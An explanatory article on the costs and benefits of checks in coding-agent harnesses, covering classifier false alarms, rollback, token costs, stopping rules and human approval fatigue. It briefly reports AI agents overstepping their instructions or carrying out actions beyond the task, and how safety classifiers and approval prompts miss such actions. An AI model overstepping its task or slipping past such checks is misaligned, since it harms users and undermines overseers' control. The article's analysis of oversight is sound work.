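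Even rare false alarms add up over a long task. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work. If each of 200 harmless actions independently had that chance of being blocked, the task would have a 55 percent chance of at least one mistaken block.

Unreliable tests have the same effect. If a test suite fails at random 1 percent of the time, a single check at the end sends back 1 percent of correct runs, while 20 checks along the way send back 18 percent at least once. Repeating each failed suite once, and sending work back only if it fails again, cuts that to about 0.2 percent. However, this rule also misses more real faults. If a timing fault shows up in half of test runs, requiring two failures lowers the chance of catching it from 50 percent to 25 percent.

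### Why rollback is hard

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment *non-serializable* if each action changes its state in place and a harness can't save that state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later. The harness then can't undo a step or copy the current state to try two continuations.

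The main example is the Docker container, an isolated environment in which many coding agents work. A tool called CRIU can save a running container, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the memory that programs share or the channels they use to communicate. After a restore, background programs may have new identification numbers and lose their links to the programs that started them. If an agent had started a database to test its work, a restore could leave the database broken even though every file was correct.

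The harness could instead start a fresh container and repeat all the earlier actions. It would have to redo any slow compiling and testing, and the result may differ because some programs depend on the time, outside systems or the order in which the computer happens to run them. In the shop, repeating all five steps would also email the accountant again.

Restoring only the files is much easier. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the final code changes of 4,012 recorded runs, partly by repeating the commands and partly from snapshots, and 4,009 matched the record. The agents had no network access, though, and the comparison covered only the final state of files under version control, so it doesn't show that a harness could restore running programs.

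Zainullina and colleagues tried two methods that need no rollback. In the first, a trained critic chooses among several proposed actions at every step, much as *SWE-VERIFIER* does at selected steps. In the second, the critic picks one of several complete attempts made in fresh containers. The table shows results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
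| No critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Critic chooses each action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Critic chooses among five finished runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

For Qwen, choosing each action worked as well as choosing among five finished runs, and it probably used much less compute because it mainly added generated tokens to a single run. For GPT-4o, choosing at the end worked better. Both models are weak by current standards, so a developer should expect smaller gains today. *SWE-VERIFIER*, for instance, tested its version of choosing each action on agents that already solved about three quarters of the tasks, and it added less than two points.

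For steps with outside effects, the protection that takes the least extra work is often to reorder the task so that the check comes first.

### Tokens and waiting time

Much of the token cost comes from rereading the agent's history, even though stored tokens are cheaper than new ones. Yang and colleagues count a stored token as a tenth of a new one and a token the agent writes as four new ones. Suppose an agent with a history of 40,000 tokens takes an extra step to run a test, writing a 100-token command and getting back 500 tokens of output. Rereading the history costs as much as 4,000 new tokens, the command 400 and the output 500, so the history accounts for over 80 percent of the total.

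The output then becomes part of the history, so its 500 tokens cost another 1,500 units over 30 later steps. A 10,000-token log would cost 10,000 units at first and 30,000 more over those steps. If the harness runs the test and reports only failures, a passing test adds no tokens.

Auto mode saves tokens by using a short check to decide when to run a longer one. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and reasons about an action only if that verdict is to block it. Anthropic reports that the first stage flagged 8.5 percent of all harmless actions and that the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

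Waiting time depends on how often a slow check runs. A three-minute test suite adds three minutes if it runs once at the end of a task, but an hour if it runs after each of 20 edits. The extra time may not matter if the task runs overnight, but it matters a great deal if a developer is waiting or the task has a time limit.

### Work after the tests pass

A harness can also save money by using a check to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues studied what agents do after one of the project's own tests first passes. The model Qwen3.6-27B reached that point in 60 percent of its runs in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. It then ran 18 more commands, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and tidy up. These commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs, but in 80 to 87 percent of those runs the agent submitted the code it already had. In another harness, SWE-agent,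 66 percent of the same model's cost came after the first pass.

The researchers tested rules that would have ended these runs earlier. A rule that only stops a run doesn't change the steps before the stop, so they could apply each rule to recorded runs and grade the unfinished code with hidden tests. Detecting a two-point change in the success rate would take 56 tasks this way, compared with about 1,200 if they ran the agent separately with and without the rule. A company could test stopping rules on its own logs this way before it builds anything.

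| Harness and rule, with Qwen3.6-27B | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, stop at the first pass | 24 to 31% | Loss of up to 3.9 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, stop when the same code passes twice | 23% | -1.0 point |
| SWE-agent, stop when the same code passes twice | 54% | -2.8 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, model trained to stop after two passes | 30% | -1.2 points |

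The second row comes from 386 new runs that the researchers used to test the rule. They had planned to call the rule safe only if they could rule out a loss of more than two points, and they couldn't. They also couldn't rule out a loss that large when they trained the model to stop. Across six training attempts, the results ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2.

Yang and colleagues explain the losses with a formula:

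change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have gone on to change its code, and *δ* the net share of those changes that would have turned a failure into a success. In SWE-agent, the rule stopped about 90 percent of runs, *u* was 40 percent and *δ* was 8 percent, which gives a loss of almost 3 points. In mini-SWE-agent, *δ* was nearly the same, but *u* was only 10 percent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative because its later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping it early saved money and slightly raised its success rate.

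Asking the agent whether it was ready to submit didn't work. At its first passing test, Qwen answered yes in only 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases, although its code was already correct in most of the cases where it continued. About 30 percent of runs with a passing test still failed the hidden tests, so there was some reason to continue, but the extra work seldom fixed those runs.

Hu and colleagues measured a narrower kind of waste, in which an agent repeats the same test without having changed its code. They studied 1,200 runs of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent with several models. Depending on the combination, this happened on 50 to 83 percent of tasks and took up to 5.4 percent of the cost. They found three common causes:

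- The agent didn't know how to run the project's tests. In one Claude Code run, it ran a test eight times the same way and got the same error about a missing module.
- It couldn't read the result, because the output was cut off, ambiguous or badly captured.
- It was stuck, and kept returning to the same diagnosis without trying a new repair.

A developer can fix the first two causes by writing down the exact test command and making sure it returns a clear result. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general principles for agents, including learning how the tests run and repeating them only after a change or new evidence. The principles cut the cost per task by 8 to 42 percent in six of eight settings. Much of the saving didn't come from running fewer repeated tests, since the principles also covered needless rereading and rewriting of scripts. The change in the number of repeated tests ranged from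 a 39 percent fall to a 46 percent rise.

Repeating a test isn't always a waste, because Yang and colleagues' rule uses the second pass as the signal to stop. But stopping then can lose tasks the agent would have solved. In mini-SWE-agent, the rule saved the cost of about 23 runs for each one lost. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $0.60. If the rule had the same effect there, it would save about $14 for each solved task it lost, which is a poor bargain if a developer then has to do the task by hand.

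### Approval between steps

Human checks take time, and people get worse at checking when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

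These are a vendor's results about its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Fatigue also seems to be only part of the problem, since more than 80 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

At such rates, approval prompts take a lot of attention and give little protection. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, users who caught 13.6 percent of those commands would answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stopped. Assuming five seconds per prompt, that would take about ten hours.

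*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar trend in reviews of code that agents submit to shared projects. As reviewers gained experience with it, their approval rate for it rose by 14.5 percentage points. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers stopped looking closely or learned which agents deserve trust.

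Approval prompts work less well when they are too frequent or uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80 of these, the harness had approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had switched off prompts rather than answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

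Research on medical alerts helps explain the decline. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. Clinicians may have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Clearer prompts would help with overload, but the harness would have to stop repeating the same prompt to address desensitisation.

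Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to stop users from approving actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than other users did, but approved more of those actions. Agents carried out 148 such actions, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

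Another option is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step, as in systems described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. That suggests they read plans more carefully, although people also reject plans because of taste. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible and require extra confirmation if it isn't. The shop's owner might then approve the plan and see only one prompt, for the email.

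### Do errors cost more the later someone finds them?

The usual argument for early checks is that late repairs cost far more. In software engineering, this claim goes back largely to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Its best-known curve, based on data from the 1970s, shows the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before delivery.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that nearly every later citation led back to that book or related work. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several others used invented examples.

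They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with records of about 47,000 defects. Developers had logged when each defect arose and when they removed it. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table shows some of the median times.

| Where the error arose | Early removal | Late removal | Ratio |
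|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system test | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 13 minutes, in system test | 1.2 |
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance test | 1.6 |

Only one of the increases that Menzies and colleagues tested was statistically significant, a threefold rise for planning errors found when developers tested individual parts of the program. They conclude that there is no general effect. They are right to reject the claim of a hundredfold increase, but their data are compatible with a modest increase. Fixes during the later tests usually took somewhat longer than early fixes, and the times varied so much that the analysis could have missed a small rise.

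The projects were also unusual in that all used the same development method, which requires reviews at every stage, and the median project had a team of six and lasted only 61 days. The data end before delivery, while companies that have reported late fixes costing over 100 times as much as early ones were describing faults found after delivery. The raw data behind those ratios are not available.

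The minutes in the table don't apply to AI agents, whose tasks may last an hour instead of months. But one explanation that Menzies and colleagues suggest, that modern tools make it easy to change code late, also applies to coding agents because they use the same tools. If the shop's agent finds its date error at step 4, it still has to change only one function.

Late repairs can still cost an agent more because its history has grown. At the token prices above, rereading during a ten-step repair costs 10,000 units when the history is 10,000 tokens long and 80,000 when it is 80,000 tokens long, so the cost rises proportionally rather than exponentially. Redoing work costs more than repairing it, so errors that force the agent to start again are a stronger reason for early checks. If the error has already reached someone outside, as the shop's email did, the cost also includes the consequences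 of whatever that person did with it. A study that ended before delivery couldn't measure those consequences.

### When the date check pays for itself

A check pays for itself after this many runs:

building cost / (*e* × *d* × *s* − *c*)

Here *e* is the share of runs that contain the error, *d* is the share of those errors the check catches, *s* is the saving from each catch, and *c* is the cost of the check per run. If *c* is larger than the expected saving per run, the check is a net loss.

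All the figures in this example are assumptions. A developer spends two hours on the date check at €60 an hour, so the check costs €120 to build. The agent misreads the dates in 4 percent of runs, and the check catches 90 percent of these errors. Each catch saves half an hour of correcting accounts, or €30, so the expected saving is €1.08 per run.

Computing and waiting cost €0.08 per run. False alarms occur in 1 percent of runs and cost €2 each, which adds €0.02. Upkeep takes 20 minutes a month and costs €20, which adds €0.10 per run because the shop runs the task 200 times a month. The total is €0.20 per run, which leaves a net saving of €0.88. The check pays for itself after 137 runs, or about three weeks.

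| What changes | Runs to break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 137 |
| A missed error costs €300 | 12 |
| The agent misreads dates in only 1% of runs | 1,715 |
| The shop runs the task only 20 times a month | Never |
| A later check would catch the same errors for €3 more each | Never |

With 20 runs a month, upkeep alone costs €1 per run, and the check loses money however long the shop keeps it. Sharing a check among more people makes it more worthwhile. Anthropic describes a check that saves each developer two minutes a week. If it took an hour to write and needed no upkeep, one person would recover that hour in 30 weeks and a team of ten would recover it in three.

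In the last row, the shop already has a gate that holds the email until the April total is right. The early check then saves only €3 per error instead of €30, since €3 is what it would cost for the agent to trace the fault back from the table. That saving is worth about €0.11 per run, less than the €0.20 the check costs.
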